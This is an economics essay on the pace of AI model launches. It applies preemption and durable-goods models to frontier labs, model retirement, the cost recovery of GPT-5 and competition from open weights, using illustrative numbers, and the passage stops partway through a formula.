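As in their model of a lone firm, each launch has a fixed cost, *F*, and a longer wait brings a bigger improvement, though each extra month adds less than the last. If *t* years have passed since the last launch, the new version is worth *g*(*t*) more per year to customers than the previous one. Either firm can launch the best version possible at the time, even if it has never launched one before. Production costs nothing, and the interest rate is *r*.

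The wait between launches depends on who chooses it and how customers pay:

| Who launches | Condition that sets the wait *t* |
|---|---|
| A planner who wants the best outcome for everyone | *g*(*t*) = *rF* + *g*′(*t*)(1 − e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *r* |
| Two rivals that rent | *g*(*t*) = *rF* |
| Two rivals that sell | *g*(*t*)(1 − e^(−*rt*)) ÷ *r* = *F* |

The planner compares launching now with launching slightly later. Society loses *g*(*t*) for each year of waiting, because the improvement goes unused. But waiting saves *rF* a year in interest on the launch cost and improves the new model at the rate *g*′(*t*). That extra quality lasts indefinitely, but only *t* years of it enter the formula, because a longer wait also postpones every later launch.

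Rivals that rent out their models launch a new one as soon as the yearly value of the improvement covers the interest on the launch cost, *F*. Rivals that sell their models launch when customers will pay just enough to cover *F*. Customers again pay only for the value of the improvement until the next launch.

The launch example from the last section can show the size of the difference. In units of $100 million, it had *g*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.5*t*) and *F* = 2, with an interest rate of 10 percent.

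| | Planner | Rivals that rent | Rivals that sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years between launches | 1.5 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| Yearly value of each improvement | $53m | $20m | $78m |
| Average launch spending per year | $133m | $448m | $67m |
| Value today of all launches, after costs | $2,024m | $0 | $1,654m |

Rivals that rent improve the product faster than the planner would. Each year they add improvements worth about $45 million a year to customers, compared with the planner's $35 million. But they spend an extra $315 million a year on launches, and the extra improvements have a lasting value of only about $97 million.

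Rivals that sell their products launch too late in this example, but they can also launch too early. If knowledge grows ten times more slowly, so that *g*(*t*) is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), the planner waits 9.9 years, rivals that rent wait 4.5 years and rivals that sell wait 8.6 years. The launches are then worth $113 million under the planner, nothing with renting and $109 million with selling.

When firms sell their products, improvement can be too fast or too slow, because competition speeds firms up while customers' limited willingness to pay slows them down. For improvements of this form, Fishman and Rob show that the pace under selling is too slow when the number in the exponent is higher than the interest rate, too fast when it is lower, and exactly right when the two are equal.

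### Why renting makes the race worse

Suppose a firm that rents out its product follows the planner's schedule and launches every year and a half. Its launches would be worth $2,024 million, and it would collect all of that in rent. A rival could then take over the whole business by launching a little earlier. To prevent this, the first firm has to launch earlier still, until there is no profit left for a rival to take. In the example, that happens when it launches every 0.45 years.

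Economists call this preemption. In an early analysis, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms with equal profits, but doesn't necessarily do so with more than two. They also found that if moving first gains firms little, they can all adopt a technology late and all benefit from the delay.

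In Fishman and Rob's model, only one of the two firms ever launches products, but the other's ability to launch determines how often it does so. The active firm can charge customers the difference in value between its best product and its rival's, so its first product rents for $20 million a year, its second for $40 million and so on. The first earns less than $9 million before the second replaces it. The firm loses money on each of its first 22 products, over about ten years, and its later profits only just repay those losses with interest.

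The rival stays out because it has much less to gain. By the tenth model, the leader collects $200 million a year. If the rival launched the eleventh, customers could still rent the tenth from the leader, so the rival could charge only $20 million. The leader would lose all $200 million, so it has a much stronger reason to launch the eleventh model itself.

Nobody benefits overall from this race. Each new model is worth $20 million a year indefinitely, a present value of $200 million, which equals the cost of launching it. Customers gain nothing because the rent rises by the full value of every improvement.

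When the firms sell, customers can keep using the model they already own, so a new one earns less and the firms have less reason to race to develop it. Each model then has a lasting value of $775 million, of which customers pay $200 million and keep the other $575 million. The firms could undo this benefit by making products that stop working after 0.45 years. Customers would then have no old model to keep using, and the outcome would be the same as with renting.

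### Is a hosted model a rented product?

Hosted access is fairly close to renting, because customers who stop paying lose the model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba launched between 9 and 18 November 2026, none of which customers can download. Anthropic promises to keep one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, available only until 9 November 2027.

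Downloadable weights are only partly like a product that a firm sells. Customers keep the model, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that weights are only one part of an AI service. Publishing them does not provide the surrounding tools, the computers to run the model or a contract that guarantees the service. Customers with old weights still have to pay for chips every month, so an old model is a weaker fallback than an old machine that runs for free.

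Labs also usually give model weights away. The condition for rivals that sell assumes customers pay for each new model, so it can't predict how often a lab will launch free models. Such a lab needs a reason other than sales revenue to pay the launch cost, and its free models also affect what other labs can charge.

Labs also use different methods for different models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept its flagship models hosted while publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but offered its 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and programming interface. So the race at the frontier is mostly between labs that rent out their models.

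### What happens if the labs take turns

The prediction that one firm makes every launch is wrong for AI. A Globaia chart based on Epoch AI's index of model capability shows that the record passed from one lab to another 12 times after March 2023.

If two labs rent out their models but take turns to launch, renting would lead to launches no faster than selling would. Each lab can charge only for its improvement over the other's latest model, and only until the other launches again. A seller's customers would pay exactly the same amount. In the example, labs that took turns would break even with three years between launches, instead of 0.45 years, and most of the benefit would go to their customers.

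Similar models have the same weakness. In *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, Riordan and Salant (1994) studied two firms that decide when to adopt a steadily improving technology and then compete on price. One firm made every adoption and earned zero total profit, as in Fishman and Rob's model. But they noted that this need not happen in other markets, such as one where firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts.

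Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments*, made technological progress uncertain. In their model, two firms decide when to buy better production equipment from outside suppliers. Usually the firms overtake each other, and customers benefit as prices fall. One firm keeps investing until all the profit is gone only if progress is predictable, the firms take turns to decide, and there is almost no delay between decisions.

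The firms still waste money by investing too often or by buying the same equipment at the same time. If both invest, price competition removes the profit each hoped for. If each expects the other to invest, neither may do so, even though one of them would profit from it. Even so, in the examples that Iskhakov and colleagues solved, the median outcome achieved more than 95 percent of the possible benefit. The examples are not estimates for any real industry, and the firms in them do no research. But the examples show how much the complete waste in Fishman and Rob's model depends on its assumptions.

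Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny lead may be enough to make rivals give up if they have no way to jump ahead. The frequent changes in which AI lab leads suggest that labs can jump ahead, so a leader can't expect its rivals to drop out.

### What if rivals need time to catch up?

Fishman and Rob assume that both firms can launch the same new model on the same day. AI developers seem to be close in capability but not equal. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

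With a delay of that length, the labs would still launch too often, but they would avoid most of the loss. If one lab rents out its models and its rival is always four months behind what the leader could launch, the rival could not profitably take over until four months later than before. The leader could therefore wait 0.78 years between launches instead of 0.45. Its launches would be worth about $1,515 million after costs, three-quarters of the planner's total.

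The leading closed labs keep overtaking one another, so the gap between them may well be shorter than four months. If so, the scenario in which labs take turns in the lead fits better than the one with a permanent leader. In both scenarios, the waste is much smaller than Fishman and Rob's model predicts.

### Customers who want different things

When customers are identical, the firm with the worse model earns nothing. In *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), customers value quality differently, and each of two firms decides once when to launch. If customers are diverse enough, one firm launches a basic product early and the other waits to launch a better one. The firm that waits earns more, and neither has to rush its launch to pre-empt the other.

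Suppose 100 customers each choose one of two models, and the better one is worth between $0 and $100 a year more to them, depending on the customer. The firm with the better model earns about $4,440 a year and its rival about $1,110. If the difference is instead worth between $40 and $100, the better model earns about $4,740 and the other only $74. Selling the worse model is therefore viable only in the first case. A wider gap in quality would raise both firms' profits by weakening price competition.

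AI customers do seem to be diverse. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies use a mix of models and have found that many tasks don't need the most advanced one. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that 84 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, which gives access to many labs' models, went to models below the state of the art. The six models that handled most of this traffic had about 77 percent of frontier performance at 2.5 percent of Claude Fable 5's price.

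A cheap model's share of tokens, however, overstates its share of revenue. If every token below the frontier cost 2.5 percent as much as a frontier token, frontier models would still earn 88 percent of the revenue with only 16 percent of the tokens. Because customers differ, some labs have a reason not to compete to build the best model, but the reward for building it is still large.

### What does a launch cost?

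In the model, knowledge is free and launching a product is expensive. The opposite is closer to the truth in a frontier lab, because experiments use far more compute than the final training runs. If labs launch too often, some of the waste is in repeated final training, testing and marketing. But a lab also chooses how much to spend on experiments between launches, a choice Fishman and Rob leave out. It could therefore do too much research even if it launched at sensible intervals, and launching more often wouldn't necessarily mean doing more research.

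Cheaper launches would not reduce the waste in the model. If a launch cost $20 million instead of $200 million, rivals that rent out their products would launch every 15 days, and the total benefit would still be zero because they would keep adding launches until the savings were gone.

In practice, AI labs launch new models often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week. Tunguz put the pace at two new models every three days. The counts differ because it is hard to define a new model, and many of the 44 are smaller or cheaper versions rather than attempts to lead the field. These counts can't show that the labs launch too often.

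### Are the labs trying to preempt each other?

Some launches look like reactions to a rival. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that OpenAI had brought forward GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3. But Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the launch was not a direct result of the "code red" that Sam Altman had declared after Google's release (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

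Even by TechRadar's account, OpenAI had planned to launch later in the same month, so it moved the launch up by less than three weeks. That is hardly enough time to train a new frontier model. A lab can speed up the release of work it has already done without spending more on research.

Same-day launches are also weak evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026). But by Amar Ujala's count, Anthropic launched 12 models and OpenAI 14 in the first 322 days of 2026. If both labs had picked their dates at random, the chance of at least one match would have been about 40 percent, or somewhat less because labs often release several models together.

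A better sign of a race would be labs that want to slow down but don't. In the example, two firms that rent would earn nothing by racing, but could share $2,024 million if they agreed to launch every year and a half. Each would then be tempted to break the agreement. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed publicly in September 2026 that the race should slow, and that new products kept coming in early October. A few weeks is too short a test, since the labs must have prepared those products earlier. The executives also gave safety rather than profit as their reason for wanting to slow down.

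Critics called the agreement a cartel. In Fishman and Rob's model, a cartel of firms that rent out their product would improve it at the best pace for society, although the cartel would keep the whole benefit. But if some customers valued the product more than others, the cartel would have reason to raise prices and improve the product too slowly.

Uncertain demand may reduce racing between rivals even without an agreement. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that repeatedly add capacity in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, the firms do better by waiting to see how it develops, and both invest together at the date that is best for society. Demand for AI is hard to predict, but a lab that waits may lose customers to a rival, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

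### Intel without AMD

The closest thing to a measurement comes from computer processors. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, asked how quickly Intel would have improved its chips if AMD, its only serious rival, had never existed. The two firms sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers. The chips hardly wear out, and 82 percent of computers bought in 2004 replaced an earlier one, so both firms also competed with chips they had already sold.

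The data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004. They include prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and the speed of each firm's chips on standard tests. Data on the chips people already owned come from household surveys.

Since Intel always had a rival in those years, Goettler and Gordon had to build a model of the industry. The firms in the model set their prices and research budgets each quarter. Research may produce a chip that is 20 percent better, and a firm that is behind finds it easier to catch up. Customers compare the new chips with the one they own and consider whether to wait for something better or cheaper. The economists chose seven numbers, such as the value customers put on speed, to make the model match 15 features of the real industry. They then removed AMD and simulated the industry 10,000 times.

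| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of a chip | $194 | $297 | $44 |
| Research spending per quarter | $830m | $1,672m | $6,672m |
| Quarters in which the best chip improves | 59.9% | 62.4% | 86.9% |

Without AMD, the best chip would improve 4.2 percent faster. Consumers would still be worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would rise by half and the faster progress wouldn't make up for that. Intel's higher profits would slightly exceed consumers' loss, so the total benefit would be about 1 percent higher.

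With no rival, Intel spends twice as much on research as the two firms do together, but improves its chips only slightly faster. Even that higher spending is only a quarter of what would be best for society. In this industry, two competing sellers seem to have done far too little research.

The durability of chips explains why a monopolist does more research. Intel's customers already have a chip that works, so Intel must offer a much better one to make another sale. Without a rival, it can also charge a high price for the upgrade, which makes research more profitable. AMD gives Intel an extra reason to improve its chips, but lowers the price Intel can charge.

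Goettler and Gordon tested this explanation by changing the market in their model. When first-time buyers arrive quickly enough, a monopolist can grow by selling to them and has less need to persuade existing owners to upgrade. The result then reverses, and two competing firms innovate faster than one. It also reverses when firms set prices without considering that a customer who buys today will probably not buy again next quarter. In that case, the best chip improves in 44.7 percent of quarters under competition and 43.8 percent under monopoly.

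The estimates depend on a simplified model that a formal statistical test rejects. For example, the model predicts an average AMD price of $123, but the actual average was $100. Modest errors could change the sign of a difference as small as 4.2 percent. The finding that both market structures fall far short of the best amount of research is more reliable, because the gap is so large.

The processor result probably doesn't apply to hosted AI. A lab that rents out its model gets paid every month whether or not it improves the model, so it doesn't need to win back customers who own an old one. The market is also growing very quickly. By Goettler and Gordon's reasoning, both facts weaken a monopolist's incentive to innovate and make it more likely that competition increases research.

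In one of their simulations, however, research falls faster under competition than under monopoly when chips wear out sooner and so are more like a rented product. Customers who will use a chip for only a short time gain less by choosing the better one, so a firm wins fewer sales by improving. AI customers who pay by the token also commit only briefly, but they can switch to a better model at once, whereas a chip owner has to buy a new chip.

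How fast products improve also depends on how much rivals learn from each other. If firms can't learn from the leader at all, a firm that falls behind eventually stops trying, and the leader then makes less effort. If they learn very easily, neither gains much by being ahead. At 40 percent of the estimated rate of learning, two equal firms improve the best chip 11.2 percent faster than a monopolist would.

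## Do old AI models compete with new ones in practice?

Intel had to compete with the old chips its customers owned, but a lab that rents out its models can shut an old one down. Labs usually keep offering the old model for a while after releasing a new one, though, and customers' choices during that time show how closely the two compete.

### How fast customers switch

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how use of the leading AI models changed when a major new one arrived. It draws on 2025 usage data published by OpenRouter, the marketplace for many labs' models, and on records of firms that used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service between July 2023 and June 2025. For launches on OpenRouter, it compares the 20 days before with the 20 days after.

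| New model | Marketplace | Use of the same lab's older models | Use of other labs' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Azure | Fell steeply | Few on offer |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | OpenRouter | No clear fall | No clear fall |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | OpenRouter | Fell almost one for one | Hardly changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025 | OpenRouter | Fell by about as much as the new model gained, but stayed substantial | Hardly changed |
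| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | OpenRouter | Not reported | No change in trend |

The Claude launches look like examples of the replacement effect. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a customer who switched and used the same number of tokens paid about the same as before. If a launch did nothing else, a lab would have little reason to pay for the research behind it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, was fast and cheap rather than especially capable, and customers seem to have put it to new uses instead of moving existing work to it.

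But 20 days is too short to show which customers a lab would have lost without the launch. Labs' shares of OpenRouter's traffic changed a lot over the year. Anthropic's peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, Google's passed 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI's grew quickly from late August. The ten leading models in December had about 60 percent of the traffic, up from about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February. A lab that launched nothing for ten months would probably have lost most of its customers, even if no single launch by a rival took many of them.

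The comparisons are also reliable only if nothing else important happened around the launch date. For example, if a coding app changed its default model that day, many users would appear to have chosen the new model when the app had switched them. OpenRouter also makes switching unusually easy, and nearly half of its recent traffic was programming, where customers adopt new models quickly. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but they also dropped older models soon after GPT-4o arrived.

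### Who stays with the old model

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped each model's OpenRouter users by the month they first tried it and checked how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. Tunguz (2025), working from the same study, put the typical loss at 60 to 70 percent of users within a month.

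A few groups stayed much longer. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the same model five months later. People who started using these models in later months stopped sooner. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned after two or three months, perhaps because they had tried other models and liked them less.

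Aubakirova and colleagues think that the loyal groups had jobs no earlier model could do. Once a model could do those jobs, its users built their software around it and had little reason to look for another. If so, labs have another reason to hurry, because the first to make a big improvement would win customers who keep paying after rivals catch up.

However, the 40 percent figure is hard to interpret. It counts anyone who came back at all in a given month, so a company that had moved 99 percent of its work to a newer model would still count as loyal, while one that started buying Claude directly from Anthropic would count as lost. Early users may also be keener than later ones.

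Azure customers seem to settle on one model. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to one model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the OpenRouter results, offers reasons people keep old models even where switching is easy. Testing a new model may cost more than it appears to, an application may depend on the old model's quirks, or the old model may be better for the job.

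Taste can also keep old models in use. The novelist Robin Sloan still uses a couple of five-year-old models because he prefers their output, as he explains in *What's an old AI model worth?* (Sloan, 2025).

### What a lab can do that a seller can't

A lab that rents out its models can cut an old model's price, withdraw the model or move its users to the successor. Labs with closed models rarely change prices. Demirer and colleagues found that in an average week, the price changed for 0.9 percent of closed-model use, compared with 10.5 percent of open-weight use. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were available.

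Companies often withdraw old models. In the best-known case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company brought the model back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to its eager-to-please manner. OpenAI (2026) said that customers had wanted more time to adapt their work and had missed the model's warmth, and that it had designed later models with this in mind.

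OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-5 and several other models. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. If the percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it represents about 900,000 people. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. OpenAI had also already made newer models the default.

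OpenAI now moves users to new models faster. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, three months after GPT-5.2 came out, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business customers get the newest models automatically and can keep older ones only for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Developers have more protection, since all the models OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February stayed available through the programming interface and software that relied on them kept working.

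Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in line with the number of models. A model with few users still needs its own chips, and those chips can't easily serve another model when demand for it rises. Because customers want more compute than Anthropic has, keeping an old model available leaves less for newer models or research.

A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted this explanation because OpenAI offers something like 100 models through its interface. But OpenAI has more customers to spread the cost over, and many of its models may be variants that are cheap to keep. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published what an extra model costs.

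Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring back a retired model. In February 2026 it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after the model's official retirement. Anthropic described this as an early experiment, done partly for users and researchers and partly for the model itself.

### Is this planned obsolescence?

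Planned obsolescence normally means shortening a product's life so that customers will buy another. OpenAI had little to gain this way from withdrawing GPT-4o, because monthly subscribers don't pay again when the model changes, though the withdrawal may have felt like planned obsolescence to users who loved the model. OpenAI reversed the decision in August 2025, which suggests that it was more worried about losing subscribers than hopeful of charging them more.

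Withdrawing an old model is less profitable because customers can usually get the same capability elsewhere for less. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level on standard tests fell a thousandfold in two years. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

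A thousandfold fall in two years is about 25 percent a month. If the price of matching a new model fell at that rate from the day it launched, a customer could get similar test results for a third of the price after four months. Much of this pressure comes from open-weight models. Some customers still pay the launch price for older closed models, so the tests must not capture everything customers care about. Even so, other companies sell most of the old technology that limits what a lab can charge, so the lab can't remove this competition by retiring its own models.

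The newest models stay expensive. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021 and the same for its first frontier reasoning model three years later. Watkins compares this to the car market, where last year's model is cheaper than this year's. Customers may also use far more tokens than before. Watkins cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that an AI agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot for a typical exchange. If a better model makes new kinds of work possible, a lab can therefore earn more from it without raising the price per token.

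Retiring a model can still harm users more than it helps the lab, even if the lab isn't trying to force upgrades. Suppose 500,000 subscribers would each pay an extra $2 a month to keep an old model, a total of $12 million a year, and serving it costs the lab $8 million a year more than moving them to the new one. If none of them would cancel over the change, the lab saves $8 million a year by retiring the old model, while those subscribers lose something worth $12 million to them. Charging extra for the old model would solve the problem, but only if enough of them would bother to pay separately.

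### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

Models now hold the lead for much less time than they used to. By Demirer and colleagues' measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led for about a year. Tunguz (2026) reported in *The AI Colander* that the average was 41 days by July 2026, counting even very small improvements. Tunguz later found that large improvements came about every three and a half months.

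A model can keep earning revenue after better models overtake it, since most of OpenRouter's traffic goes to models well behind the frontier. How long this lasts is poorly documented. *Wasted large language models* (2026) argues that developers need better data on when models fall out of use to judge whether training another is worthwhile.

In Dario Amodei's account, each model earns back its own cost, and labs lose money only because they are already paying for a bigger successor. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, tests this on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so the analysis counts all of the company's revenue between the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It estimates this at about $6 billion, based on press reports and the company's own statements.

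Serving users, including free ones, cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. These figures exclude research and the roughly 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed to Microsoft.

Sevilla and colleagues then compared the gross profit with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development between the release of o3 in April and the launch of GPT-5. GPT-5 recovered around 40 percent of that spending in its four months. At the same rate, it would have needed about ten months to recover all of it. With the margin that Anthropic reached in the first half of 2026, 66 cents on each dollar of revenue, it would have needed about five months.

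Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of costs is somewhat arbitrary. The $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research in those months, including work unrelated to GPT-5 and work that will help later models, but it leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that GPT-5 built on.

More fundamentally, the calculation doesn't compare OpenAI's profit with what it would have earned without GPT-5. Many of its customers would have kept paying for the older models in August, and some would have left by December, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The return on the research is the difference GPT-5 made to profit, which could be much smaller than $2 billion, or much larger if GPT-5 kept customers who then stayed for years.

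Anthropic's results since then are more encouraging for the labs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, even after paying for that quarter's research. The company had projected $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). But its loss in the next quarter showed how quickly compute costs can wipe out such a profit.

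### Why a shorter life can lead to more research

If a model earns money for only a few months, it brings in less, which should make research less attractive. But a lab that stops improving its models also loses income, because rivals keep launching new ones.

Suppose a lab makes $500 million a month, before research costs, while its model is competitive. Once a rival launches something better, it makes only $100 million a month, from the few customers who stay. By spending $1.5 billion on research, the lab can have a new model ready at that moment and keep making $500 million a month until the rival's next launch. Each new model therefore earns the lab an extra $400 million a month over that period.

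| Time between the rival's launches | Gain from each new model | Lab's yearly research | Profit for the year after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $4.8bn | $1.5bn | $4.5bn |
| 6 months | $2.4bn | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
| 4 months | $1.6bn | $4.5bn | $1.5bn |
| 3 months | $1.2bn | None | $1.2bn |

When the rival launches every four months instead of once a year, each dollar of research earns the lab only a third as much, yet the lab spends three times as much on research. It still makes more than the $1.2 billion a year it would earn if it stopped developing new models. If the rival launches every three months, a new model no longer pays for itself and the lab stops developing them. As the earning life of a model shortens, research spending can therefore rise at first and then fall abruptly.

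A lab would give up sooner if more customers stayed with its old model. If loyal customers brought in $200 million a month instead of $100 million, each new model would add only $300 million a month to the lab's revenue. Launching every four months would then add $1.2 billion for each $1.5 billion spent on research. Loyal customers make a successful model more valuable, but they also reduce the revenue a lab loses if it stops improving the model.

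Whether the extra research is worthwhile for everyone depends on how much each launch improves the model. If each of three launches in a year improved it as much as a single yearly launch would, users would get three times the progress for three times the money. If the lab just split the same progress across three launches, the additional $3 billion would only give users some of it earlier.

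## How do open-weight release and copying change the return on the next model?

The rival in that example was a company that charged for its models and could raise its prices, retire a model or go out of business. A rival open-weight model is usually free, and it stays available even if its developer regrets releasing it or goes bankrupt.

A free model limits what other labs can charge for a better one. It also takes away the profit they could make without improving their own models, which can give them more reason to develop better ones. But if free models catch up quickly, a lab has only a short time to earn back the cost of its research.

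### What a free rival does to the incentive to improve

Suppose 100 customers value a lab's current model at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100 a year, and running it costs nothing. With no rival, the lab does best by charging $50, which brings in $2,500 a year. If someone releases a free model that is just as good, the lab earns nothing.

Now suppose the lab can improve its model. The improvement might be worth an extra $10 a year to every customer, or it might raise the model's value to each customer by 10 percent.

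| | No free rival | Free model as good as the lab's current one |
|---|---|---|
| Income without research | $2,500 | $0 |
| Income after an improvement worth $10 to everyone | $3,025 | $1,000 |
| Gain from that improvement | $525 | $1,000 |
| Income after an improvement of 10 percent | $2,750 | $250 |
| Gain from that improvement | $250 | $250 |

The free model eliminates the lab's income but doesn't make either improvement less worthwhile. The gain from the $10 improvement nearly doubles, because a lab that faces a free rival can sell the upgrade to all 100 customers, while a lab without a rival keeps its price high and serves only 55. This is the replacement effect in reverse, since the lab no longer has an old profit to protect.

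Free models can give a lab more reason to improve its own model but leave it short of money to do so. If the $10 improvement cost $900 and lasted a year, a lab without a rival could easily afford it but would lose money on it. A lab with a free rival would make a profit of $100, but it would need investors to pay for the research because it would have no income to start with.

Open models also make it harder for labs to keep prices high together. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that if the frontier labs tacitly agreed to charge more, many customers could switch to less capable open models, because changing provider takes little effort. How much this limits prices depends on the work. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that people who rely on coding agents will always pay more for the best one, and its writer would pay $2,000 a month. A slightly worse free model would hardly limit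 the price for those customers.

### How long does a lead have to last?

The lab in the table keeps its gain only until a free model offers the same improvement. Suppose research costs 60 and gives the lab a lead worth 10 a month. If free models take 12 months to catch up, the lab earns 120 and makes a profit of 60. If they take 6 months, it breaks even. If they take 4 months, it earns 40 and loses 20, so it won't do the research.

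Users would have benefited long after the copying. If the improvement stayed useful for five years and was worth 10 a month throughout, its total value would be 600, ten times the cost of the research. With a lag of four months, 560 of that would have gone to users. The lab refuses the project anyway, unless it has some other source of income. (If another lab would soon have made the same discovery, much less is lost.)

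The monthly value of the lead matters as much as its length. With a lag of four months, the research pays for itself if the lead is worth more than 15 a month. AI revenue has grown so fast that a short lead may now be worth more than a long one was two years ago. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than forty times its revenue for all of 2024. Research has also become more expensive, so four months may not be long enough, but it isn't obviously too short.

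Most estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier. In early 2026 the gap was four months, or about 8 points on Epoch AI's broad index of capability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in some fields, including six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months.

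A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. In June 2026, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that a closed model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model scored 60. Customers decide what to pay by comparing the models available at the time, so a lab that improves its models quickly can charge high prices even if others will match each one in a few months.

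With the invented numbers above, research would lose money at a lag of four months and make money at seven. So if a month's lead were worth the same in cybersecurity as in general capability, a lab could have reason to fund a cybersecurity project and reject a general one that cost the same.

### Do customers move to the free model?

A cheap model reduces a lab's income only if customers use it. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduces research by Nagle and Daniel Yue on how much value organisations lose by overlooking open models. MIT Sloan attributes high markups on closed models partly to the small number of companies selling them, and quotes advice to choose the right tool for the job rather than the popular one.

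The high prices of closed models give labs a strong reason to stay ahead if customers pay them because the models are better at the job. If customers pay mainly out of habit, the prices give labs little reason to improve their models and will fall as buyers learn about the alternatives. Interconnects leans towards the first explanation, arguing that many businesses would like to switch but open models still do badly at tasks unlike those they were trained on.

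Interconnects still expects many companies to pick an open model that is good enough for a particular task and keep using it, because setting up a replacement is expensive. Like the owner of a durable good, such a company will return to a lab only for a model whose improvement is worth more than the cost of switching, so the lab earns nothing from that customer by releasing a modest upgrade. Open weights may thus weaken the case for small improvements at routine work while leaving a strong case for models that can do new things.

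### How open should a lab be?

A lab can choose how easy its own models are to copy and adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, studies this choice in a market with two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer sells the only model, and another company, the deployer, adapts it and builds an app with it. In the second, an entrant offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two models.

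The incumbent sets a high or low fee for each use and decides how open to be, from publishing some documentation to releasing weights and tools. Openness makes its own model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer makes a better app and more people use it. But the published material also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later. Experience has the opposite effect, since a deployer that has worked with the incumbent's model for a while can adapt the next version more cheaply. If the developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when

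*kQ* ≥ *η*.

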